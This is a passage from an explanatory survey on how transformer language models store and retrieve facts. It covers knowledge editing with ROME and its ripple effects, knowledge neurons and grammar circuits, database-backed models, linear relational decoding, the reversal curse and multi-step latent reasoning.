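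An edit can also fail to carry over to a synonym for the subject. Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that ROME changes associations between particular tokens, and that MLP layers store such patterns rather than knowledge.

The tests support the first conclusion better than the second. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL connected Canada with Ottawa in both directions and recommended a dentist for the complaint under all three names tested. Training on varied text had produced more flexible results than a single edit did, so the facts the edit was meant to replace may not share its weaknesses.

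### Whether the old fact is still there

A reader of the DeepMind study proposed investigating how Pythia stores an athlete's sport by retraining MLP layers 2 to 6 on the full list of athletes with one sport changed, penalising unnecessary changes, and seeing which weights moved. Neel Nanda replied that this would not show whether the training had altered the stored fact or added a new fact elsewhere that cancels the old one. In his view, ROME adds a "louder" fact that overrides the original.

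The formula partly supports him. L contains the term −Wk, so the edit does subtract the edited layer's own output for that name. But it leaves the other layers alone. Suppose five layers each add 1 to the score for baseball when the model reads Jeter's name. An edit that replaces one layer's contribution with 6 for basketball gives

basketball: 6, baseball: 4

The model answers "basketball", although four fifths of the old signal remains. Now suppose the prompt uses a nickname whose key responds only half as strongly to the edit, so that r is 0.5, while the five layers still recognise the player as before:

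basketball: 3, baseball: 4.5

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an edit could succeed on the exact name and fail on a synonym, with the model giving its old answer again.

The edit doesn't change what earlier layers add to the residual stream, because those layers run first and their weights stay the same. A linear probe that could read "baseball" from those layers' output before the edit could read it just as well afterwards. Nanda's objection therefore counts against using ROME to locate or delete a fact, but not against the claim that weights store facts, since the objection depends on other weights still holding the old fact.

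### Facts that should change as a result

If Jeter became a basketball player, his team would have five players on court instead of nine on the field. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. Their example is Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, which also changes his league and his country of residence.

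The RippleEdits test set contains about 5,000 edits and six kinds of follow-up question. One edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column shows the same tests applied to Jeter's change of sport.

| Test | After giving Prince a new sibling | After moving Jeter to basketball |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is Carminowe's sibling | Basketball's players include Jeter |
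| Composition with facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Jeter's sport uses a hoop |
| Composition through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | Hannah Jeter's husband plays basketball |
| Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | Derek Sanderson Jeter plays basketball |
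| Preservation of other answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister | Any second sport he plays stays the same |
| Specificity to the relation | Prince's mother is the same | His birthplace is the same |

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the six tests. Larger models handled the consequences of an edit better. Edits to people and things that appear often in training text led to more logical errors, so an edit to someone as famous as O'Neal would probably be more prone to them.

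Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results, though it still left plenty of errors. A model that can work out some of the consequences of a fact it has just read has at least part of the necessary reasoning ability, so the failures after editing come largely from how the edit stores the fact. The fine-tuning experiments support this, since models recalled newly learned facts but often couldn't use them as a step towards another answer.

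Some of these tests require more than an edit can reasonably specify. Many of the edits in RippleEdits are deliberately false, such as making London the capital of France, and it is unclear how many other facts should change as a result. If Jeter had played basketball, he presumably would not have joined the New York Yankees, but the edit doesn't determine which team he would have joined instead. Cohen and colleagues limit the problem by testing only facts within two steps of the edited one.

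Edited models have had particular difficulty with questions that need two steps. Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Yao and colleagues, who edited a model to change Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then have placed his studies in Boston instead of Dublin. Edited models answered about 50% of such questions correctly, compared with 90% of simple rewordings. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) describes the same weakness and notes that performance falls further as the number of steps increases.

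### Edits to newer models

Knock-on effects remained an open problem in 2025 and 2026. *ChainEdit* (2025) identifies logical generalisation as the hardest kind and uses logical rules to spread an edit to related facts. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) tries to predict an edit's side effects from how entangled the model's representations are.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied 100 edits about popular subjects from RippleEdits to models that generate text by filling in hidden tokens. For comparison, it used Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, which generate text from left to right. Before asking follow-up questions, the study checked whether each edit had worked. Between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits passed, depending on the conditions.

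The low end of that range is far below ROME's near-perfect scores on CounterFact, partly because most of the people and things in these edits have names several tokens long. A version of MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers, often failed the first check for this reason. With a correction for long names, many more edits succeeded. The test was also stricter, because the model had to generate the new answer instead of only ranking it above the old one.

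These results don't reliably rank the methods on the follow-up questions. The questions covered only the edits that had passed the first check, and a method that succeeded on 18 edits may have succeeded on the 18 easiest. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on the leading closed models because rewriting a fact requires access to the weights.

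## Whether facts are stored apart from grammar

A model needs a rule of English and a fact about O'Neal to write "Shaquille O'Neal plays basketball", but it may not store the two separately. The neurons that make "plays" more likely than "play" could also help make "basketball" more likely than "baseball", and an edit that gives a player a new sport could change weights that also handle verb endings. To test this, researchers have to run the same experiments on grammar and on facts and compare the results.

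### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a few MLP neurons express each fact. They tested the smaller version of BERT, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, on 27,738 facts from ParaRel, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). BERT filled the gap in prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and the researchers scored every neuron at that position.

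Let w be the neuron's normal value on a prompt, and let P(v) be the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value v instead. The score is

score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. The calculation raises the neuron from zero to its normal value and adds up the effect on the answer along the way. The integral works out to

score = P(w) − P(0)

which is the probability that the answer loses if this one neuron falls to zero. If "Dublin" normally has a probability of 60%, and 45% with the neuron at zero, the neuron scores 0.15.

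A neuron can also score highly for reasons unrelated to the fact, such as favouring any noun in that position. The researchers tried to remove such neurons by using about nine wordings of each fact. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth as high as the top neuron. They then kept only those that most of the wordings shared, adjusting the cutoff until the facts in a relation had two to five neurons on average.

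This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. The filter relies on the assumption that grammatical requirements change with the wording while the fact stays the same. But every wording of "capital of" has to be completed with the name of a city, so a neuron that makes city names in general more likely would pass the filter.

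Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29% of its original value. Doubling the neurons' values raised it by 31%. Setting the most active neurons to zero instead changed the probability by only 1.5%.

A neuron gets a high score if setting it to zero lowers the answer's probability, so the method largely guarantees that the result will be a drop. The size of the drop is more informative. A relative loss of 29% would lower the probability of "Dublin" from 60% to about 43%, and it may well still be the most likely word.

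In another test, which used sentences from the web, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 at a gap where the fact's answer belonged and 0.019 at a random gap in other text about the same subject. But the missing words were also of different kinds, so the neurons could be responding to the need for a city name.

Dai and colleagues also tried changing facts by editing these neurons. They subtracted the vector for the old answer from each neuron's output weights, then added eight times the vector for a new one. The model ranked the new answer first in 34.4% of cases, while the same edit to random neurons never worked.

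"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" describes erasing a whole relation from BERT, such as people's places of birth, by setting the output weights of 20 neurons to zero. The damage was measured by perplexity, which rises when the model gives the correct words less probability. Across four relations, perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on the erased relation but by only 1% to 10% on the others, so the edits were fairly specific to one kind of fact. These tests compared only different kinds of fact, so they don't show whether the edits also affected BERT's grammar.

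### The same search applied to grammar

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* applied the method to agreement between nouns and determiners (words such as "this" and "those"). For example, English allows "those" but not "that" in "Carl cures ___ horses". The researchers put each of 283 combinations of determiner and noun into 1,000 sentences.

Neuron 1094 in layer 9 of BERT was identified for every combination with "these" or "those", and neuron 2096 in layer 10 for most combinations with "this" or "that". Neither was identified for determiners of the opposite grammatical number. Both are in the upper part of the network, where Dai and colleagues had found most of their knowledge neurons.

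Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely and most singular words more likely. The effect extended to "two", "both" and "several", which weren't used to find the neuron, and to "scattered", which often comes before a plural noun but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues took this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

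Removing the neurons flipped at most 5.2% of BERT's choices of determiner, on a test where BERT had started with a perfect score. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues, in which edits based on knowledge neurons produced the new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the test set.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because they come from different models and different tests. The grammar test removed a neuron's contribution and counted the answers that changed, while the fact test wrote in a new answer and counted how often the model gave it. Still, the low figures are evidence against the idea that two to five neurons hold either a rule or a fact. Suppressing the neurons for subject–verb agreement had an even weaker effect in the larger Llama 2 7B than in GPT-2, which the researchers attributed to each neuron mattering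 less in a bigger model.

Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", which make certain words more likely in certain contexts. They argued that such a pattern may resemble a grammatical rule or a fact without being exactly either, and that it doesn't amount to knowledge. They also suggested that the same mechanism may produce both grammatical agreement and facts.

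### Causal traces of grammar

Niu and colleagues also repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. For facts, Meng and colleagues had found an early site, where MLP layers matter at the last token of the subject, and a late site, where attention matters at the end of the prompt. When Niu and colleagues traced examples of grammatical agreement, they couldn't distinguish the two sites. Many traces of individual facts didn't show this two-site pattern either. They concluded that tracing doesn't separate facts from grammar.

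The averages in their appendix fit that conclusion less well. The early MLP site does appear when results are averaged over many facts, along with a weaker MLP effect near the end of the prompt. Determiner-noun agreement does not show this pattern of early MLP layers and late attention. For subject-verb agreement, the MLPs matter most in layers 30 to 35, well after attention peaks at around layer 25.

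Prompts that depend on a fact differ on average from prompts that depend on a grammatical rule, although a single trace may not be enough to tell which kind a prompt is. One plausible reason is that a model has to look up the person to name O'Neal's sport, but only has to detect whether the subject is plural to choose between "is" and "are".

### Whether a shared location means shared content

The small associative memory from earlier shows why facts and grammar can share a layer and still be separate. This time, one column links O'Neal to his sport and the other links a plural subject to its verb:

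| | Column for O'Neal | Column for a plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| basketball | 1 | 0 |
| are | 0 | 1 |

Both associations are in the same grid and have the same form, so a method for finding or editing the weights behind "basketball" would work just as well for "are". Changing O'Neal's column doesn't affect the verb, but if the two keys overlapped, editing one association would disturb the other. Experiments are needed to determine whether the keys overlap in a real model, because finding both kinds of association in the same layer doesn't show whether they do.

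In at least one published example from BERT, the neurons for a fact were different from the singular and plural neurons. Dai and colleagues list neuron 2141 in layer 9 and neuron 1122 in layer 10 for the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. Each layer has 3,072 neurons, so finding a fact and a grammatical feature in the same layer is weak evidence that they share a mechanism.

Both teams also scored neurons only at the gap, where BERT has to turn what it has computed into a word. Pythia 2.8B looks up an athlete's sport in early layers, at the position of the name. If BERT does something similar, a search at the gap would miss the lookup and find only the last stage, which every prediction goes through whether it depends on a fact or on a rule.

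Niu and colleagues' grammar edit did not carry over to a similar sentence. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is", but the edited model still used plural verbs after "The pilots near the taxi drivers".

The edit created an exception for "the authors" and left the rule for plural subjects in place. Such a narrow change would be a success when editing a fact, since giving Derek Jeter a new sport shouldn't affect Babe Ruth, but it is a failure when editing a rule that covers all plural subjects. ROME can evidently attach a new word to a particular phrase, but that doesn't show that the model stores agreement as a list of phrases.

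Facts may still be stored in the MLP layers even though suppressing neurons has weak effects. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that several groups of neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B could each support the same answer. The answer's probability fell by less than 20% as long as one group stayed active, but typically by 40% to 60% when they suppressed every group. Each group also helped with other facts, so the groups were not simply redundant.

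Changing a few neurons may therefore not be enough to change a model's answer. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou studied GPT-2 large and Llama 7B. They significantly changed predictions by intervening on 300 neurons that directly promote the answer, or on 1,000 neurons that activate those. Even 1,000 is a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of neurons in each model. They also counted units in attention heads as neurons, and found that both attention and MLP layers store facts.

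On this evidence, Niu and colleagues are right that a fact isn't stored in a handful of MLP neurons, and that the methods used to find such neurons work on more than facts. Testing their suggestion that facts and grammar share a mechanism would require directly comparing the parts of the model that each uses.

### Comparing whole circuits

Hanna and colleagues made such a comparison in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Five of their tasks tested formal competence, such as subject–verb agreement and forming the plurals of invented words. The others tested functional competence, such as naming a country's capital.

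The researchers treated the model as a network of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. They tested a circuit by keeping its connections intact and replacing the signals on all the others with signals from a different prompt, such as one about Italy instead of France. On average, the circuit for subject–verb agreement needed only 0.71% of a model's connections.

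They then measured how far two circuits overlap:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

The median overlap across all pairs of tasks was 0.11. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have this overlap if they shared 20 of their 180 distinct connections. If grammar had its own region, the grammar circuits should overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with the circuits for other tasks.

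The researchers also ran each circuit on the other tasks. Here, a score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does when every signal comes from the wrong prompt.

| Tasks compared | Median overlap | Median score on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

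The overlap figures give little support for a separate grammar region. Grammar circuits share few connections with the circuit for capital cities, but they also share few with each other. The same model seems to use largely different connections for verb agreement and for the plurals of invented words.

The division between formal and functional tasks is clearer when circuits are tested on tasks other than their own. A circuit for one formal task usually did poorly on other formal tasks and even worse on functional ones. When the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one group, while naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country formed another. The division became clearer still when the researchers built circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of connections.

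Every circuit included all of the model's MLP layers. This helps explain why Niu and colleagues found facts and grammar in the same layers of BERT, since comparing layers can hardly separate tasks that all use every layer. Hanna and colleagues attribute most, but not all, of the overlap between circuits to these shared layers. When they left out the connections common to all the circuits, the median overlap fell from 0.11 to 0.10.

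The only world knowledge Hanna and colleagues tested was capital cities, and the results could differ for athletes' sports. The results also come from models trained in the ordinary way, and a model designed to separate facts from grammar could keep them further apart.

### Swapping the facts and keeping the sentences

Dugan and colleagues showed how far this separation can go in a very small model. They trained one-layer transformers on artificial sentences about authors and their books, using an MLP they had already prepared to store the facts. They then replaced the entire MLP with one that stored different facts, without further training.

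The transformer gave the new facts with more than 99% accuracy, and its loss on words that didn't depend on a fact rose by less than about 3%. The rest of the model had learned to write the sentences and retrieve facts from the MLP without depending on which facts the MLP stored.

Swapping the MLP also edited facts better than changing its weights. Each method's score depended on whether the model gave the new answer, gave it under other wordings too, and left other facts alone. With 10% of the facts changed, swapping scored about twice as high as ROME, MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit.

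This is good evidence that a transformer can keep its facts in a replaceable part, but weak evidence that ordinary models do. In a simpler recall task, Dugan and colleagues had to alter the transformer's design to make it rely on the MLP. Artificial sentences about books also require far less grammar than ordinary English. In a standard model with dozens of layers, each MLP layer helps with many tasks, so replacing one would probably do much more damage.

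### Training a model with its facts in a database

Another way to separate facts from language is to discourage the model from memorising the facts. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 382 million weights on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and stored many of the facts in an outside database.

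The method has three main steps:

1. A language model marks specific facts in the training text, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and copies each into the database as a triple. This produced 54.6 million triples.
2. During training, the new model learns to write a query, such as one for Napoleon's date of birth, at the point where the text needs the fact. The value that the database returns is left out of the loss.
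3. In use, the model writes a query, receives the closest match from the database and continues the sentence.

The second step works because gradient descent stores a fact only if doing so lowers the loss. If the returned word "basketball" doesn't count towards the loss, training does little to link it to O'Neal's name.

The models did about as well as ordinary ones of the same size on five tests of general language understanding, and they predicted Wikipedia text better. Two other tests checked what the largest model could still do without its database. One measured the share of statements in its generated biographies that a trusted source supported. The other used short statements with a missing fact and counted an answer as correct if the right word was among the model's top five predictions.

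| | Supported statements in biographies | Missing facts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Model with its database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Same model, database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

The separation was far from complete. Without the database, the model still completed 38.5% of the missing facts (last row), about three quarters of the ordinary model's score. Some of these answers must be guesses, since the questions come from LAMA, where a model can score fairly well by guessing. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some facts remain in the weights. In a check on invented authors, the model's loss on the hidden values stayed high throughout training, so it did not seem to be memorising them. Facts could still have entered the weights through sentences that the marking step missed.

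Deleting facts from the database did little harm to anything else. The researchers tested this on a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, using TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. After they deleted the entries for 5% of the data, a statistical test did not distinguish the model from one that had never trained on those facts, and the model's general performance did not fall. A leading method that removes facts by further training reduced general performance.

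However, the design doesn't separate all world knowledge from grammar, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave general knowledge in the weights, such as the fact that a person has a mother and a place of birth. For O'Neal, the database would supply "basketball", but the weights would still have to encode that people play sports and that the sentence needs the name of one.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written queries with vectors. When the model is about to state a fact, it produces a special marker, and its internal vector at that point serves as the query. Software finds the closest vector in the database and inserts the text stored with it. The database can therefore hold facts that don't fit neatly into triples.

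During training, each marked fact comes with a question, such as "What sport did Shaquille O'Neal play?" Let f be the model's vector just before it states his sport, and q its vector for the question. Besides predicting ordinary text, the model learns to reduce

−log [exp(f · q / τ) / Σ exp(f · q′ / τ)]

where the sum runs over all the questions in the current batch of training examples, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the closest matches count. The loss is low when f is closer to the question about O'Neal's sport than to questions about other people or about O'Neal's height. A second term does the same in reverse, from questions to facts.

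The model therefore still has to identify who the sentence is about and what information is needed. The database handles only the last step, from "O'Neal's sport" to "basketball", so part of the lookup, in the sense used for Pythia, still happens in the weights.

The 360-million-weight version predicted text better than an existing model of the same size trained on 40 times as much data, and it maintained its performance on language-understanding tests. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, it scored about as well as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model this small could not store so many facts in its weights, so the score depends heavily on the database. The standard database contained about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, and the largest contained 2.2 billion.

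Feldman and colleagues contrast their approach with MemSinks, a 2025 method that confines memorised material to particular weights but keeps it inside the model. MemSinks is closer to a separate store of facts within a transformer, which ordinary training doesn't seem to produce.

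## Whether the stored facts form a structure, and whether that is knowledge

Two models could name the right sport for every athlete but store the facts differently. One might hold a list of separate pairs, such as O'Neal with basketball and Jeter with baseball, while the other holds the same facts in an organised form, with a single way of reading out any athlete's sport and links from each sport to its rules and players. Since both models name every sport correctly, distinguishing them requires either questions that a list could answer only with extra entries or an examination of how each model computes its answers.

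### One linear map for a whole relation

If facts are stored as a list, the link from O'Neal to basketball has nothing in common with the link from Lionel Messi to soccer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a transformer gets from each athlete to his sport in the same way. They worked mainly with GPT-J, collected more than 10,000 facts covering 47 relations, and used the facts that the model completed correctly.

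Let s be the vector at the last token of a subject's name in a middle layer, and o the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer. The computation F that leads from s to o runs through many layers and isn't linear. Close to any one subject s₀, though, it is roughly

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J, the Jacobian, is a grid that records how much each entry of the output changes when an entry of s changes slightly. The researchers averaged this approximation over eight subjects to get one formula for the relation, which they called a linear relational embedding:

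LRE(s) = βWs + b

W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ. The constant β, 2.25 for GPT-J, corrects for W understating how much the output changes between subjects. If the model handled every athlete as a special case, a formula derived from eight athletes would not work for others.

An invented example with four-entry vectors shows what such a map can do.

| | basketball | soccer | United States | Argentina |
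|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Messi | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A map for "plays the sport of" copies the entries for basketball and soccer, and a map for "is from the country of" copies the entries for the two countries. Neither map contains anything about O'Neal or Messi.

The formula's top word matched GPT-J's answer for 78% of athletes when the relation was worded "plays the sport of", and for 78% and 81% with two other wordings. Hernandez and colleagues also used an approximate inverse of W to calculate how to change an athlete's vector so that the model would name a different sport. GPT-J then gave the new sport 90% of the time, so the map captures something that the model uses. Google DeepMind's team had in effect found a similar map in Pythia 2.8B, where one attention head reads every athlete's sport with the same weights.

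For 48% of the 47 relations, the formula recovered the model's answers for most subjects. It did worst on companies' chief executives, where no linear method the researchers tried matched more than 6% of the model's answers, although GPT-J named 69 of the executives correctly. Most of the other relations on which it failed also had names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

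Newer models show the same spread. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) fitted such maps to OLMo-3-7B and matched its answers for 87.5% of countries' capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They could largely predict which maps would work without using the relation. They put each name into the neutral prompt "… is known for", estimated which words the name's vector made likely, and checked how highly the model's eventual answer ranked. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with the map's success (0.74).

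A linear map therefore seems to work when the subject's vector already contains the answer prominently, as it often does for athletes' sports. When Rohweder and colleagues had models write freely about 318 athletes, the text mentioned the right sport for 69% of them. For people's fathers, the figure was 11%. Maps also did better than predicted for relations with only a few possible answers, which probably helps with sports too.

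These results show that facts can be read out in a common format, but not that they were stored by a common rule. A lookup could write "basketball" into each player's vector from a separate entry, and a single map could still read the sport from all of them. The DeepMind team suspected that Pythia's lookup was close to such a list. Even so, a list whose entries share a format is more organised than a table of word sequences, because the model can apply one operation to every entry.

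### Facts that run in one direction

A database that stores the triple (Daphne Barrington, director of, *A Journey Through Time*) can return the film given the director, or the director given the film. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models trained on such a fact in one order could not answer questions posed in the other order.

The researchers invented Barrington and other celebrities for this experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts in which the name always came before the description and 30 in which it always came after, with each fact worded 30 ways. They also included other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed. They then asked the model about the facts it had seen in only one order, using new wordings.

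| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the question gave the description, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same set. Smaller versions of GPT-3 and a 7-billion-weight Llama model failed in the same way.

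The effect was weaker for real facts. GPT-4 could name the parents of popular celebrities 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name from these pairs, GPT-4 named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. GPT-4's training might have made it avoid discussing private individuals, so the researchers repeated the test on Llama models without such training and found the same asymmetry.

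The way that training changes weights explains most of this. A gradient step on "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" changes what the model predicts after reading the name. In an associative memory with a column for each input and a row for each output, it fills one cell:

| | Input: Barrington | Input: the film |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Barrington | 0 | 0 |
| Output: the film | 1 | 0 |

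Answering "Who directed *A Journey Through Time*?" requires the top-right cell, which this sentence never changes. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model, in which training only on forward facts leaves the weights for the reverse facts at zero, so the right name scores the same as every wrong one. ROME edits work in only one direction for a similar reason.

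In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributed the reversal failure to word order and rejected the explanation that models don't understand which relations are inverses of each other. Training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. Berglund and colleagues had also found that models reverse a fact easily when the sentence is in the prompt. So the failure comes from how training stores the fact. It should matter little for O'Neal, whom thousands of texts describe in both orders, but it is more likely to affect an obscure player who appears only in lists that give the name before the team.

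The asymmetry has shrunk in more recent models but not disappeared. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether each model could produce a fact when prompted with the article text that preceded it. For the facts GPT-5 could produce this way, it correctly answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse ones. The gap of about nine points fell to two when the model could reason before answering. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

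The reverse direction was no harder with multiple-choice questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. That doesn't quite follow, because a multiple-choice question supplies the missing name. For example, one of their facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If "Oasis" is among the options for who first played there, a model can recall the Boardwalk from "Oasis" and choose that option, without needing a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. Reasoning before the answer could help in the same way, since the model can list candidates and check each one.

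*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines the internals of models that had overcome the reversal curse. Their training hid parts of sentences for them to fill in, so they sometimes had to predict the name from the description. BERT-large then correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about the fictional celebrities, and a 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 model answered 45%. Both scored 0% when the training never hid the name.

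If the models had learned one two-way fact, its forward and reverse versions should have had similar internal vectors, or at least differed in some regular way. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the two vectors were far apart, and a linear probe often couldn't distinguish the shift between them from a shift to another fact. In Gemma, this was true even when the other fact was unrelated. They conclude that the models had stored two entries, though their test could have missed a non-linear link.

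*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that the reversal curse arises because a model represents the same thing differently when reading it as a subject than when predicting it as an answer. On that view, Barrington as the subject of a sentence about directing a film and Barrington as the answer to a question are not fully the same item inside the model. The paper's proposed designs depend on telling the model in advance where the concepts are, so they are not yet a general fix.

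### Two-step questions

A person asked how many players O'Neal's team has on court can answer "five" without having read that about O'Neal, by recalling that he plays basketball and that a basketball team has five players on court. To do the same, a model has to use the result of one lookup as the starting point for another.

Combining two facts, such as an athlete's sport and the number of players on a team in that sport, is fairly easy if the model writes out its steps. Once "basketball" is in the text, it enters at the bottom layer, and the model can look up facts about it from there. If the model writes nothing out, it has to complete both lookups in one pass through its layers. If the early layers that look up the sport also hold the fact that basketball teams have five players, the vector has already passed those layers by the time it contains "basketball", so the model would need a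 copy of the second fact in a later layer.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several earlier studies that fit this account. They found that models often fail two-step questions even when they can answer each step separately, and that the higher layers often don't use the intermediate answer even when the model has retrieved it. In the fine-tuning experiments of Dai and colleagues, copying a name's vectors to different layers fixed many failed chains, which also suggests that facts are in the wrong layers. However, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the common assumption that successive layers handle successive steps.

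Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a clear case of a model chaining facts internally. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin would not have produced that change.

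It is harder to tell how often models combine facts this way, because many two-step questions have shortcuts. Articles about O'Neal may well mention a "starting five", which would let a model connect him with the number directly. Tests with invented facts rule out such shortcuts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and found that the models could not combine two of these facts without writing out the steps, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. One plausible reason is that models see real facts in many contexts during ordinary training, which makes those facts available in more layers than facts learned through fine-tuning.

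Real facts are therefore a better guide to how models use ordinary knowledge, provided the questions are unusual enough. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required them to answer immediately. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score below 5%.

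| | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four steps. The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without this filler, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. It is unclear why the filler helps so much. Extra tokens give the model more positions to compute at but no more layers, so it can't use them to pass a result from a late layer back to an early one, as it can by writing a word.

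Greenblatt also warns that Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn off reasoning. He used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden. Claude Opus 4 also did better on this test than the newer Opus 4.5. Still, the improvement since GPT-4 is large, and the O'Neal question is easier than most questions on the test because both of its facts are very well known.

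Smaller models can fail to chain facts even when they don't have to recall them. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu gave models a prompt with three people's birth years, followed by statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked for Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. Models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat that. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but lost most of their advantage over guessing when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the statements. These models were trained only to predict text. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, could follow two or three steps perfectly when Greenblatt put tables of all the facts in the prompt and repeated the problem. A model's ability to combine facts is thus partly separate from its knowledge of them, and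 training has to produce both.

### Maps of places, times and categories

An organised body of knowledge might also place related things near one another. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) looked for such an arrangement in Llama 2. Linear probes could estimate where a place is, or when a person lived or an event happened, from the model's internal vectors. For latitude, the probe has the form

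latitude ≈ w · x + c

where x is the vector for the place's name, and w and c are the same for every place. If the formula works for cities that the probe was not trained on, the vectors must be arranged partly by geography. Nothing in a list of separate pairs would require that.

A probe can easily make stored facts look more ordered than they are. Pythia 2.8B's vectors have 2,560 entries, so a linear probe with one weight per entry could normally fit any labels for 1,500 athletes, even random ones. Hernandez and colleagues note that a probe may learn the task by itself, and mention comparing it with a control task as a remedy. Testing the probe on new names also guards against this. But the model might still never use the information the probe finds, even when someone asks which of two cities is further north.

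Text already contains some order of this kind. Writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, and Louwerse and Benesh (2012) found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. A model that predicts text well will probably learn such patterns, whether or not it ever uses them as a map.

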